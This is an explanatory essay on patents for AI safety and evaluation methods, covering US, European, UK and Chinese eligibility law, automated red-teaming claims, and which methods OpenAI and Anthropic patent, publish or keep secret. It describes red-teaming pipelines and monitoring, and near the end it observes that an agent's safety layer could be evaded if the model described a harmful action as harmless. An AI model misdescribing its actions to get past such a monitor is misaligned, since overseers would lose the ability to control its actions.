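# Patents on AI Safety and Evaluation Techniques: Effects on Rivals and on the Spread of Methods

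## What a patent is, and the safety methods it could cover

Companies that build AI models need ways to make the models behave as intended (called alignment), test them before release, and monitor them once people are using them. Here, "safety method" means any such technique. A company that invents a safety method can sometimes patent it. It isn't obvious whether patenting a better way to test or align a model leads other developers to use it more or less.

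A patent on a safety method could slow its spread, because the owner can forbid others to use it. But it could also help the method spread, because the applicant has to publish how it works, and a company with no prospect of a patent might have kept it secret. Whether a method spreads matters more for AI safety than for most inventions, because a developer without access to a better test may release a model whose faults harm people who never chose to use it.

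### What a patent gives its owner

A patent is a right, granted by the state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor must disclose the invention in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. The usual term is 20 years from the filing date, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights. After that, anyone may use the invention. In the United States, a patent expires early if its owner stops paying the maintenance fees that the patent office (USPTO) collects 3½, 7½ and 11½ years after grant. A patent on an AI method filed in 2022 could still be in force in 2042, which is a long time in AI.

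A patent applies only in the countries where the inventor obtained it, so developers can generally use the method freely elsewhere. An inventor can apply to individual national offices or to a regional one such as the European Patent Office, or file a single international application that has the effect of many national ones. A developer who trains a model abroad using a method patented in the United States may still be unable to sell that model there. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, a patent on a process also lets its owner keep out imported products "made by that process". A court would have to decide whether a trained model counts as such a product.

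A patent is only a right to exclude others from using an invention, not a licence to use it, as the USPTO stresses. Suppose developer A patents a way of having one model write test questions for another, and developer B then patents a trick that makes those questions more varied. B needs A's permission to run its improved method, because running it means running A's method too, and A needs B's permission to add the trick.

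How much a patent covers depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not do without permission. A US application published on 27 July 2023, *Performance of a Neural Network Using Automatically Uncovered Failure Cases* (2023), shows how this works for a safety method. Claim 1 describes three steps:

1. A neural network generates a set of test inputs.
2. A target network, the one under test, processes them and produces outputs.
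3. The method identifies the inputs whose outputs fail one or more criteria.

This is automated red-teaming, which means using a model to attack one's own system and find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Claims 12, 13 and 16 of the same application each include everything in claim 1 and add a condition, so each covers less than claim 1 does. Claim 12 lists things the outputs should not contain, among them offensive content, misinformation and private information. Claim 13 adds a classifier network that estimates how likely each output is to fail, and claim 16 uses the failures to adjust the target network.

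A developer infringes a claim only by doing everything in it. The leading modern case on this rule for methods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc.* (2014). The patent covered a way of delivering website content from a network of servers, and one step was "tagging" the files to store on those servers. Limelight carried out several of the steps but left the tagging to its customers. A jury awarded Akamai more than $40 million. The Supreme Court held that Limelight could not be liable for inducing infringement when nobody had carried out, or was responsible for, all the steps. It left the lower court to decide when a company is responsible for steps that its customers perform.

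Under this rule, the red-teaming claim (claim 1) does not cover a developer whose staff write the test questions by hand, because that developer skips step one, however closely the rest of its procedure matches. The claim would cover a developer that has a model write the questions and also performs the other two steps. Having thought of the idea independently would generally be no defense. When an outside testing firm writes questions with a model and gives them to a developer to run, the two divide the steps much as Limelight and its customers did.

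A patent applicant cannot stop others from using a method until a patent office grants the claims. In the US, however, once the patent is granted, the owner can seek a reasonable royalty for use going back to the date the application was published, provided the user actually knew of the application and the granted claim is substantially identical to the published one.

### Dates, publication and counting

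A patent office grants a claim only if it covers eligible subject matter, which is a difficult condition for software to meet, and the invention is new and not obvious. The office judges newness against the prior art, which is roughly everything that was public anywhere in the world, including foreign patents, before the priority date (usually the date of the first filing). Calvin and Leung (2020) point out in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that an owner cannot enforce a patent abroad, but the patent can still prevent someone else from patenting the invention there.

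An inventor's own paper can also count against a patent application. Some countries allow a grace period, usually of 6 to 12 months, for inventors who disclose before they file. In others, a conference talk even one day before filing can defeat the application. AI researchers publish fast, so a company that wants a patent has good reason to file before announcing. Four of OpenAI's video patents share the priority date 14 February 2024, according to the patent-analysis firm PatentVest. OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, the next day.

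In many countries, the patent office publishes an application about 18 months after its priority date. If the red-teaming application followed that timetable, its priority date was in late January 2022, just before a well-known paper on the same idea appeared. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), posted on 7 February 2022, described using one language model to write test cases for another. It could not count as prior art against a January priority date. If it had been posted before the priority date, it could have defeated the application in any country without a grace period.

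The 18-month delay before applications are published also makes recent activity hard to see. OpenAI long had a reputation for relying on trade secrets and avoiding patents. Private Law Theory's *OpenAI’s granted large language model (LLM) patents*, a repost of a 2024 blog article, says that view is years out of date and attributes the error partly to this delay. Similarly, a search made in October 2026 will miss most applications first filed after about April 2025.

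A count of "AI safety patents" also misleads unless the reader knows whether it counts filings, patent families or distinct inventions. An inventor who seeks protection in five countries makes at least five filings for one invention, so analysts group filings for the same invention into a patent family. *Openai Patent Portfolio*, by the Indian patent-services firm IIPRD, lists 63 OpenAI filings in 37 families. PatentVest counts 69 families but only about 34 to 36 distinct inventions, because OpenAI files the same invention in several ways.

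### Secrecy, publication and copyright

A developer can keep a new safety method as a trade secret instead of patenting it. The law protects the secret only while the holder takes adequate measures to keep it confidential. A trade secret needs no application and has no fixed expiry date, but another company may independently work out the same method and even patent it. WIPO warns that this company could then demand a fee from the original inventor or stop it from using the method, except where national law lets a prior user continue.

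The developer can instead publish the method. A description that anyone can read becomes prior art, so nobody who files later can validly patent the same thing. Lawyers call this defensive publication when a company does it to block patents, but the effect is the same whatever the motive. PatentVest says that OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training chatbots, without patenting it, and describes such ideas as "owned by no one". Publication blocks later patents on what the paper discloses or makes obvious, but a later inventor can still patent a real improvement, and WIPO notes that most patents are for improvements.

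Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method behind it, so a rival can write its own code to do the same thing.

A developer can combine these choices, for example by patenting a general procedure, publishing a paper about it, and keeping the training data and exact test questions secret. Calvin and Leung found that AI companies were already mixing patents, trade secrets and open-source licences in 2020, and that several of the largest patent holders also shared much of their research. They did not investigate trade secrets in detail because information about them is so hard to get. This difficulty affects any study of the subject, so the methods companies share or patent are much better documented than the ones they withhold.

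### Three groups of safety methods

OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company submission to an international transparency scheme, mentions aligning a model to human preferences, red-teaming it, and adding "monitoring and enforcement" to the product. These correspond to three groups of safety methods: alignment training, evaluation and monitoring.

For each group, it matters whether outsiders can tell that a developer is using a method. Patent owners mostly have to find infringers themselves, so they will struggle to enforce a patent on a method whose use they can't detect. Such methods are also the easiest to keep secret.

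**Alignment training** changes the model itself. In the version that relies on human feedback, people choose the better of two responses from the model, and training steers it towards the kind of answer they prefer. Another version replaces many of those judgments with written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) explains how Anthropic did this for its Claude models. First, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles. Then an AI system, also guided by the principles, picks the less harmful of two answers, and those choices replace human ratings in further training. Anthropic published the principles in full.

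Outsiders can read a company's principles but can't see its training, which takes place on the company's own computers. A model's polite refusal to help with a crime looks much the same whether the model was trained using human raters or a written list of principles. To find out which method a rival used, an outsider would depend mostly on what the rival chose to publish or on documents that emerged in a lawsuit.

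**Evaluation** measures a model without necessarily changing it. For example, DeepMind (2022), Google's AI laboratory, described an automated red-teaming system in which a "red" language model writes prompts, the target model answers, and a classifier marks the answers that are offensive or leak private data. Evaluation also includes capability tests. Testers might give a model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes, to learn how dangerous it would be if misused.

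Most of this testing happens in-house before release and leaves no trace in the product. But developers have a reason to talk about it, because a test reassures customers and governments only if they hear about it. So outsiders tend to learn about an evaluation method from the developer's own reports. A developer worried about someone else's patent could therefore have an incentive to describe its tests vaguely. This is conjecture, but if it happens, the harm would not show up in a count of lawsuits.

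**Monitoring** takes place while people use the model. One method is an output classifier, a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks answers and flags or blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* say that the company regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, in response to how people use its models. Monitoring also includes reviewing the actions of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. A human or automated reviewer can read the record of those steps and stop the agent if, for example, it tries to delete files unrelated to its task.

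Outsiders can see some of this. A user notices when an answer is cut off, but can't always tell whether a classifier intervened or the model declined by itself. Determined outsiders can learn more by probing, and Anthropic pays people to find weaknesses in its classifier systems. The review of agents is harder to observe when a developer runs it on internal systems than when a company sells it as a product, because customers can see the alerts and read the manual.

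If visibility were the only factor, secrecy would probably suit alignment training best, and patents would probably be easiest to enforce for monitoring products. Other pressures, such as researchers' wish to publish, work against this pattern.

### Exclusion and disclosure

A patent on any of these methods has two opposing effects on how widely the method is used. It reduces use by excluding rivals, who must leave the method alone or invent a way around it if they cannot get permission or don't want to pay for it. The patent application also increases use by disclosing how the method works. Readers can apply it at once where no patent is in force, build on it, or wait for the patent to expire.

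Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the inventor would have done without a patent. A patent discloses a method that the inventor would otherwise have kept secret, but if the inventor would have published it freely, the patent mainly excludes others from using it. Automated red-teaming looks like the second case. The paper by Perez and colleagues was public more than 17 months before the similar patent application appeared, so developers would learn little from a patent granted on that application, and it could still keep some of them from using the method. By contrast, if a company had meant to keep a system for reviewing agents on its own servers, other developers might never learn how it works without the patent application.

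## Which safety and evaluation methods qualify for a patent

Patent offices publish most applications, whether or not they grant them. A developer whose application fails may therefore have shown its rivals how a safety method works without gaining the right to stop them from using it. Whether an application succeeds depends on four tests.

To qualify for a patent, a safety or evaluation method must be the kind of thing that patents can cover (eligible subject matter). It must also be new and not obvious, and the application must describe it in enough detail. Courts can apply the same tests after a patent is granted and may find it invalid.

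### Eligible subject matter in the United States

US law allows patents on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. The Supreme Court has held that laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas are exceptions. Disputes about software are nearly always about abstract ideas, which include mathematical calculations and long-standing business practices.

The current test comes from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International* (2014). Alice had patented a computerised go-between for financial trades, which tracked what each party could afford and let through only the trades that both could settle. Judges now take two steps:

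1. They ask whether the focus of the claim is an abstract idea. For software, this mostly means asking whether the claimed advance is a specific improvement in what computers can do, or a process that merely uses a computer as a tool.
2. If the focus is an abstract idea, they look for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claim significantly more than a claim on the idea itself.

Alice's claims failed both steps. Settling trades through an intermediary is an old commercial practice, and doing it on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

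In April 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held that applying an established machine-learning method to a new kind of data is not enough to be eligible for a patent. It was the court's first decision on the question. The opinion, *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.*, appears as an appendix to Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025).

Recentive had four patents on scheduling live events and on deciding which television stations show which games. In a representative claim, a neural network or similar model takes in facts such as venue availability and ticket prices. It trains repeatedly on past events, produces a schedule that favours a chosen goal such as attendance, and updates the schedule when the facts change.

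Recentive conceded that it was not claiming machine learning itself, and its patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique". It argued that its models adjusted to live data and found patterns people couldn't see. The court replied that repeated training and adjustment are "incident to the very nature of machine learning". It found no explanation in the claims or the description of how the technology was improved, and it did not count doing a human's job faster as an improvement. At step two, Recentive argued that its inventive concept was using machine learning to make and update schedules, but this was the abstract idea itself. The court did not rule out patents on improvements to the models themselves.

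Recentive Analytics objected that much of the inventive work in machine learning lies in adapting a model to a problem nobody had used it for, and that inventors who can't patent this work will keep it secret. Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* includes among its questions the objection that the court confused eligibility with the separate tests for novelty, obviousness and adequate description. The US Supreme Court turned down Recentive's petition on 8 December 2025, according to the docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

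The ruling can make evaluation methods harder to patent, because many of them use a standard model to do what human testers used to do, such as writing hostile questions or marking answers.

### The DeepMind application

*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), a US patent office decision, reached the opposite result. It concerned a DeepMind application on continual learning, or training one model on a series of tasks. A neural network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

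DeepMind's claim starts with a model that has already learned one task. The method estimates how important each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) is to that task. It then trains the model on a second task, with a penalty based on those importance estimates. The claim doesn't fix the formula, but in a simple version, training would minimise

L(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L is the error on the second task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the first task, Fᵢ is its importance to the first task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing an important parameter adds a large penalty, so training mostly changes the parameters that matter less to the first task.

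In March 2025 the office's appeal board upheld an examiner's rejection of the claim as obvious and, on its own initiative, added a rejection for ineligibility. In September a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, threw out the ineligibility rejection. Squires (2025), in *Ex parte Desjardins*, accepted that the claim includes a mathematical calculation. But he found that the claim as a whole improves how the model itself operates, because the model learns a new task while keeping its performance on the old one. According to the application, one model could then do several jobs, which saves storage.

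Squires warned that the board's reasoning would make many AI inventions unpatentable, and said examiners should rely mainly on the other three tests to keep patents within proper limits. He left the obviousness rejection in place, so DeepMind still had no patent, even though it had won on eligibility.

The Desjardins decision doesn't mention Recentive. The two decisions can be reconciled, since DeepMind changed how training works and Recentive put ordinary training to a new use. But the patent office and the Federal Circuit differ in how generously they read a claim, and the court doesn't have to follow the office. A developer could therefore get a patent under Desjardins and then lose it in court when suing a rival for infringement.

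### Guidance and rulings since Desjardins

The office made Desjardins binding on its examiners and appeal board in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) told examiners how to apply the decision (the MPEP is their manual). They should first check whether the application describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise a technical improvement. Merely asserting that the method is better isn't enough. They should then check that the claim includes the steps that produce the improvement, though the claim needn't mention the benefit.

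Kim's examples of eligible inventions include methods of scanning for viruses and of detecting suspicious activity on a computer network. Both closely resemble the monitoring methods that AI developers use. But on 11 March 2026, in a case between Columbia University and Gen Digital, the Federal Circuit found that claims on detecting malware were abstract at step one. Columbia had relied on improvements such as "selective emulation", which means running only chosen parts of a suspect program in a simulated environment. According to Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026), the court found that the relevant claims didn't require these improvements. The court sent the case back for a decision on step two, so those claims might still survive.

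Two other rulings in 2026 extended Recentive. Crouch's *The Recentive Ratchet* (2026) reports that in February the court struck down a patent that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and its licensee had asserted against Amazon's Alexa. The patent applied case-based reasoning, an established AI technique, to questions in ordinary language. Rensselaer argued that its database of past cases and keywords was unconventional, but according to Mondaq's *Natural Language Processing Patent Invalidated As Subject Matter Ineligible*, Rensselaer didn't rebut testimony from Amazon's expert that such databases were routine.

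In July the court rejected claims on using a "deep learning device" to analyse photographs of teeth. Some of the claims required training on more than 1,000 labelled images. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the court treated this as an ordinary part of machine learning, and that the patents themselves listed suitable off-the-shelf networks. A developer that trained a standard classifier on 1,000 examples of bomb-making advice would have much the same difficulty patenting its method. Neither ruling binds later panels, but both show that judges readily apply Recentive to subjects other than television schedules.

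Alignment training is probably the easiest of the three groups of safety methods to patent in the US, because a new training procedure can change how the model works. Monitoring methods can qualify when the claim describes a specific technical mechanism. Evaluation methods look hardest to patent, since a test may reveal a great deal about a model without improving it.

Davis (2026) reports in *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles* that lawyers saw better prospects for AI inventions at the USPTO than a year before, but said that persuading the office could still be hard. Congress could change the eligibility test through the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025 and which would replace the judge-made exceptions with a list in the statute. Shah (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Reforms Keep Chasing The Wrong Fixes*, is sceptical of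 such lists because a list of what is patentable today could be wrong tomorrow, and because Congress wrote the existing law broadly on purpose.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs and mathematical methods "as such" from patenting. The European Patent Office (EPO) reads this narrowly, and a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, even an ordinary computer.

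The harder test is inventive step, the European name for non-obviousness. Only features that contribute to a technical effect count, usually by helping to solve a technical problem. Under the EPO's examination guidelines, classifying text purely by its content serves a linguistic purpose rather than a technical one. This could be a serious obstacle for a classifier that sorts harmful answers from harmless ones. A method that runs the same classifier with much less computation might have a better chance.

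The United Kingdom moved to the European approach in February 2026, when its Supreme Court decided *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*. The case concerned a neural network that recommends music or other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The applicant argued that a neural network isn't a computer program. The court disagreed, because a network is a set of instructions for manipulating data, whatever machine runs it. But the court also found that the claim wasn't for a program "as such", because the network needs hardware to run on, and that the UK patent office had been wrong to refuse it on that ground.

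The applicant didn't win a patent. The UK Supreme Court sent the case back to the patent office to filter out features that contribute nothing to the invention's technical character, then test the rest for novelty and inventive step. British examiners had never done this filtering before, and the court declined to define it further. UK applicants can now easily show that a safety method is eligible for a patent, but it is harder to predict whether the method will pass the inventive step test.

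China's approach resembles Europe's more than America's. Chinese patent law excludes rules and methods for mental activities, so an algorithm alone doesn't qualify. For other claims, examiners ask whether the claim as a whole uses technical means to solve a technical problem and achieve a technical effect. A training method that makes better use of a computer's hardware is more likely to qualify than an abstract scoring rule.

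### Novelty and a developer's own papers

An invention is new unless a single earlier document or disclosure contains everything in the claim. If that document is the developer's own paper, its effect on the patent application depends on where the developer applies.

In the United States, inventors can file for a patent up to one year after publishing their invention. Europe has no general grace period, so inventors must file before publishing, with narrow exceptions such as when someone leaks the invention in breach of confidence. China has a six-month grace period, but it also covers only special cases.

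Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* on 12 June 2017. They trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of video clips. The inventors had until 12 June 2018 to apply for a US patent on what the paper disclosed, but in Europe they had to apply before posting it.

The same rule applies to *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's paper on training with written principles. The researchers posted it on 15 December 2022, so they had until 15 December 2023 to file for a US patent.

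The American grace period doesn't protect an inventor if another laboratory independently publishes the same idea first, because that paper counts against any application filed afterwards. If the inventor publishes first, a rival's later paper on the same idea doesn't count against an application filed before the grace period ends. American law therefore gives developers some reason to publish quickly, but a developer that also wants European patents has to file before publishing.

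### Non-obviousness

A claim can be new and still fail because it is obvious. To show that a claim is obvious, an examiner may combine several earlier documents if a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them and could have expected the result to work.

Constitutional AI shows the difference between a method being new and being non-obvious. The 2017 paper relied on human judgments, so a claim on replacing them with the judgments of a model that follows written principles would be new compared with that paper. But an examiner could cite earlier work in which models had judged text, and argue that using those judgments for training was the obvious next step. The applicant might answer that nobody could have been confident that a model's judgments were good enough to train on.

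This test may stop more safety patents than eligibility does, because AI researchers publish so much and so many of their papers combine or slightly alter known methods. DeepMind's application failed this test.

### Sufficient description

A patent applicant has to explain how to carry out the invention across the full breadth of the claim. An applicant who claims every way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests can't describe just one and leave readers to discover the others.

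An applicant doesn't have to publish its code. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* points out that OpenAI's patents describe the architecture and training of its models only broadly. A commenter on the article doubted that this would be enough in Europe. One of the claims relies on "user instructions" without specifying what they are, and the commenter thought that AI applicants would also have to disclose training data, which few would want to do. The EPO has refused an application on a neural network because it didn't specify suitable training data. In the United States, Crouch criticised a pending OpenAI claim that covers little more than editing text with a language model, because the application didn't appear to disclose a fundamentally new way of doing so.

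A full description of an alignment method might include the principles that guide the model and the kind of examples it trains on, which may be the details the developer most wanted to keep secret.

### A worked example: two claims on automated red-teaming

The following claims are an illustration and don't come from a real application. Suppose that a developer files them at the end of 2026.

**The broad claim** covers a method of testing a language model, in which:

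- a second language model writes prompts;
- the model under test answers them;
- a classifier identifies the harmful answers; and
- the second model writes further prompts based on the ones that produced harmful answers.

**The narrow claim** includes all of this and adds that the method:

- records the activations of the model under test, which are the numbers passing between its layers, as it answers each prompt;
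- groups the answers whose activations are similar;
- estimates the share of harmful answers in each group, and how uncertain that estimate is; and
- divides the next round of prompts among the groups in proportion to the uncertainty.

The aim is to avoid wasting prompts on questions the tester has already settled. If 5 of the 10 answers in one group are harmful, the estimated share is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.16. If 10 of the 1,000 answers in another group are harmful, the estimate is 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.003. The first group would get about 50 times as many of the next prompts. Suppose the application reports experiments in which this method finds as many distinct faults as ordinary red-teaming with a fifth of the prompts.

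**Eligibility.** In an American court, the broad claim would probably fail under Recentive because it uses standard models to do what human testers do and doesn't describe how any of them works better. The narrow claim has a decent chance of passing because it describes a mechanism that saves computation, though a judge might still see only statistics on an ordinary computer. In *In re McFadden* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that improving generic calculations on a standard computer is still abstract "without more", according to Mondaq's *USPTO And Federal Circuit Decisions Reveal Patent Eligibility Parameters For AI Use*. In Europe and the UK, both claims would pass this stage because they need a computer.

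**Novelty.** The broad claim fails everywhere because the 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues had already described all of the claim's steps, including using earlier prompts to produce more successful ones. The narrow claim is new unless a single document also describes its grouping and allocation steps.

**Non-obviousness.** The narrow claim is most at risk on this requirement. An examiner could combine the 2022 paper with one on grouping activations and a textbook on sampling. The developer would reply that nobody had a reason to combine them, and point to the fivefold saving as a surprising result. In Europe, the definition of a harmful answer would probably not count toward non-obviousness, so the developer would have to rely on the technical benefit of using fewer prompts.

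The broad claim covers every kind of prompt-writing model and classifier, so the developer would have to show in the patent's description that a skilled person could make the method work across that whole range. For the narrow claim, the developer would have to describe which layers to record and how to measure similarity, which it already knows.

The Federal Circuit reached a similar result in *Ceiva Opco v. Amazon* (2026), a case about digital picture frames. According to Legal 500's *Opco Offers A Claim-Drafting Lesson For AI Patents* (2026), the court revived a claim that specified how a separate user interface, a server and the frame interacted, but rejected claims in three related patents that broadly described what the system should do.

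The details that help the narrow claim survive also make it easier to avoid. A rival could group answers by their wording instead of their activations, or give every group the same number of prompts. Either change omits a step the claim requires, so the rival wouldn't infringe, although it might need more prompts to find the same faults. An outside tester who can reach the model only through its public interface can't record the activations, so the narrow claim wouldn't cover that tester either, whereas the broad claim would have covered both the tester and the rival.

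## What leading developers patent, keep secret or publish

A developer may keep a safety method secret or publish it, rather than patent it, if rivals could easily avoid any patent claim narrow enough to survive in court.

### The choice as a calculation

Suppose a developer would otherwise keep a method secret. Its gain from patenting the method is roughly

d × s × E − D − F

where:

- d is the chance of detecting a rival's infringement;
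- s is the chance that the claim survives a challenge in court;
- E is the value of excluding rivals, or of charging them for permission;
- D is the cost of disclosure, meaning the profit lost when rivals read how the method works; and
- F is the cost of filing the patent and keeping it in force.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a filter that blocks harmful answers in a public product with an alignment training recipe that runs only on the developer's own computers.

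| | Visible output filter | Hidden training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting infringement (d) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the claim survives (s) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value of exclusion (E) | $10 million | $40 million |
| Cost of disclosure (D) | $0.3 million | $8 million |
| Cost of filing (F) | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Gain from a patent, compared with secrecy | $2.0 million | −$7.1 million |

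Exclusive use of the recipe is worth four times as much as exclusive use of the filter, and the recipe's patent claim is a little more likely to survive. But the developer would hardly ever catch a rival using the recipe, and rivals would learn something from the application that they couldn't have learned by watching the product. The developer would lose $6.1 million on the patent even if the claim were certain to survive. The patent would break even only if the chance of detection rose from 5% to about 40%.

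The developer usually pays the cost of disclosure even if the application fails. That cost depends on how long the secret would have lasted. If rivals had an even chance of working out the recipe themselves, disclosure would cost about $4 million instead of $8 million, and the developer would lose $3.1 million by patenting. The right to exclude rivals is worth less to OpenAI, which has pledged to use its patents only defensively.

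A developer that keeps its training methods secret can still lose some of the benefit, because rivals can copy what its model does without knowing those methods. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* covers Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing. It reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include AI labs that trained their own models on the answers of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of the year, so at that rate these customers paid it about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though some of them presumably broke the terms in other ways.

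A patent on Anthropic's training method would probably do little to stop other labs from copying Claude by training on its answers, because they don't have to carry out the steps that produced Claude.

### Reasons to publish

AI researchers build their careers on published papers, so a company that forbids publication may struggle to hire them. Papers on safety can also improve a company's standing with customers and governments. Disclosing the hidden recipe would cost the developer $8 million, so if these benefits were worth $10 million, it would gain $2 million by publishing. If they were worth only $5 million, it would lose $3 million and should keep the recipe secret.

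A developer that has already decided to publish will bear the cost of disclosure whether or not it files for a patent, so it only has to consider whether the patent would earn back the filing cost. For the hidden recipe, the patent would be worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $1 million, which leaves $0.9 million after the filing cost. On these numbers, the developer should file an application before publishing the paper.

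OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have patented their best-known alignment methods. The American grace period for patenting the method in OpenAI's paper on human preferences ended in June 2018, but OpenAI filed no patents of its own before mid-2022, according to PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026). The grace period for Anthropic's Constitutional AI ended in December 2023. An application filed by then would normally have become public by June 2025, but PatentVest's account of Anthropic's patents a year later doesn't include one. Publication delays are therefore unlikely to explain why no patents on these methods have appeared.

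One possible reason is that OpenAI had little use for excluding rivals in 2018. According to IPKat, it began as a non-profit in 2015 and created its for-profit subsidiary only in 2019. Another possible reason is that patents on basic research might annoy the researchers OpenAI hoped to attract by publishing. In the example above, filing would be a mistake if it lost the company more than $0.9 million worth of goodwill.

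In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether openness by AI developers is good for everyone else, and considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he worried that sharing code and science could make the race to build advanced AI so close that a developer would lose if it used a safety method that slowed its work or limited its model's performance. He thought openness about safety techniques was plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations.

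Bostrom's distinction is harder to apply when a safety method also makes a better product. Training on human feedback, for example, helped to make ChatGPT useful as well as better behaved. By publishing the method, OpenAI gave its competitors a way to both align their models and compete with ChatGPT. The distinction is easier to apply to a test for dangerous hacking skills. Rivals gain little commercially from adopting the test, and the developer that invented it may even benefit if they do, since an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Publishing such a test could therefore be an easy choice.

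### Does OpenAI patent only what rivals can see?

PatentVest counts 69 patent families owned by OpenAI as of July 2026. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself, 16 came with Rain Neuromorphics, a chip start-up, and four came with Rockset, a database company. PatentVest says that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. It also says that OpenAI has no patents on the architecture of its models, on recipes for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) or on alignment methods.

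This is what the calculation above would predict, and many of the patents fit. They cover features that any user can see, such as the Canvas editing window and the timeline for directing a video made with Sora. But several filings in PatentVest's own list concern training, which outsiders can't watch:

- US11887367B1 describes how to train an agent to use a computer. A small model learns from hand-labelled recordings which clicks and key presses caused each change on the screen. It then labels a much larger collection of internet videos, and a second model learns from those.
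- US12073299B2 has "contrastive pre-training" in its title. It describes a way of training models that turn text and code into numbers for searching by meaning.
- US2025348482A1 describes using a slow, elaborate search assistant to write examples for training a faster one.

PatentVest's statement about training can therefore be true only of the general recipe for OpenAI's main models. The rule about visibility has a fair number of exceptions.

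PatentVest also has a commercial interest, since it sells patent analysis and legal services. When it launched the report, PatentVest (2026) quoted one of its business development managers predicting more patent litigation over generative AI, but warned readers not to treat the report as a legal conclusion about the claims' scope or validity. PatentVest worked mostly from the patents' descriptions and did not read the claims closely, so when it says that an OpenAI patent "covers" something, the patent may let OpenAI block only a small part of it.

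### OpenAI's safety filings

At least four of the filings on PatentVest's list describe safety methods. Two of the four are applications, which OpenAI cannot yet enforce. Published US applications have numbers ending in A1, while granted patents have numbers ending in B1 or B2.

The first application, US2024362421A1, is for a classifier that flags text that is sexual, hateful, violent or about self-harm. PatentVest describes a training loop that repeatedly cleans the data and retunes the classifier until the results stabilize. The method is also meant to detect classifiers that react to one loaded word and ignore the rest of the sentence.

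OpenAI had already published a good deal about this kind of system. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explained how to define the categories of harmful content, write instructions for the people labelling examples, check the quality of the data and find rare kinds of harmful text. OpenAI also announced free access to its classifiers in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, but only for checking text generated through its own API, so a rival with its own model would have learned more from the paper.

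The paper came out in August 2022. The patent application has a 2024 publication number, so OpenAI probably first filed between July 2022 and June 2023. That is early enough for the American grace period, but in Europe the paper would count against OpenAI unless the company filed before posting it. OpenAI seems to have published the method, offered the resulting tool to its customers for free, and applied for a patent within about a year.

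OpenAI's patent on removing personal information from text, US12387007B2, is in force. Removing this information is difficult because the same detail, such as a name, can be public in a news story but private in a medical record. According to PatentVest, a large "teacher" model learns to distinguish these cases, and OpenAI then trains a smaller, cheaper "student" model to do the same.

OpenAI (2025) said that it had built a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal information in training data. Nobody outside the company can see the tool doing this, so this patent is another poor fit for PatentVest's rule. OpenAI released a version for free on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), and presented it as practical infrastructure for developers who want to build AI safely. According to the blog post *Privacy filter*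 (2026), the model is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also gives users permission under any OpenAI patents that the released software would otherwise infringe. That permission includes US12387007B2 if it covers Privacy Filter, but the patent may not cover the tool, because two tools can do the same job in different ways.

US12406207B2, also granted, describes OpenAI's platform for building custom versions of ChatGPT. It includes an automated evaluator that checks whether each new assistant complies with OpenAI's policies before the public can use it. This is an evaluation method, although PatentVest says elsewhere that OpenAI has no patents on evaluation. PatentVest may mean tests that measure what a new model can do. The patent's effect on other developers depends on whether its claims also require the rest of the platform. If they do, a rival could run the same policy check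 on assistants its users built another way.

The remaining application, US2025348183A1, describes an agent that operates ordinary programs through a nearly invisible window laid over the screen. The software sends a screenshot to a model, which returns an action, such as a click. A safety layer first checks the model's written description of the action and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A separate check confirms that the click will land on the right button. This is monitoring, but a harmful action could get past the safety layer if the model described it as harmless.

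### A claim that includes alignment

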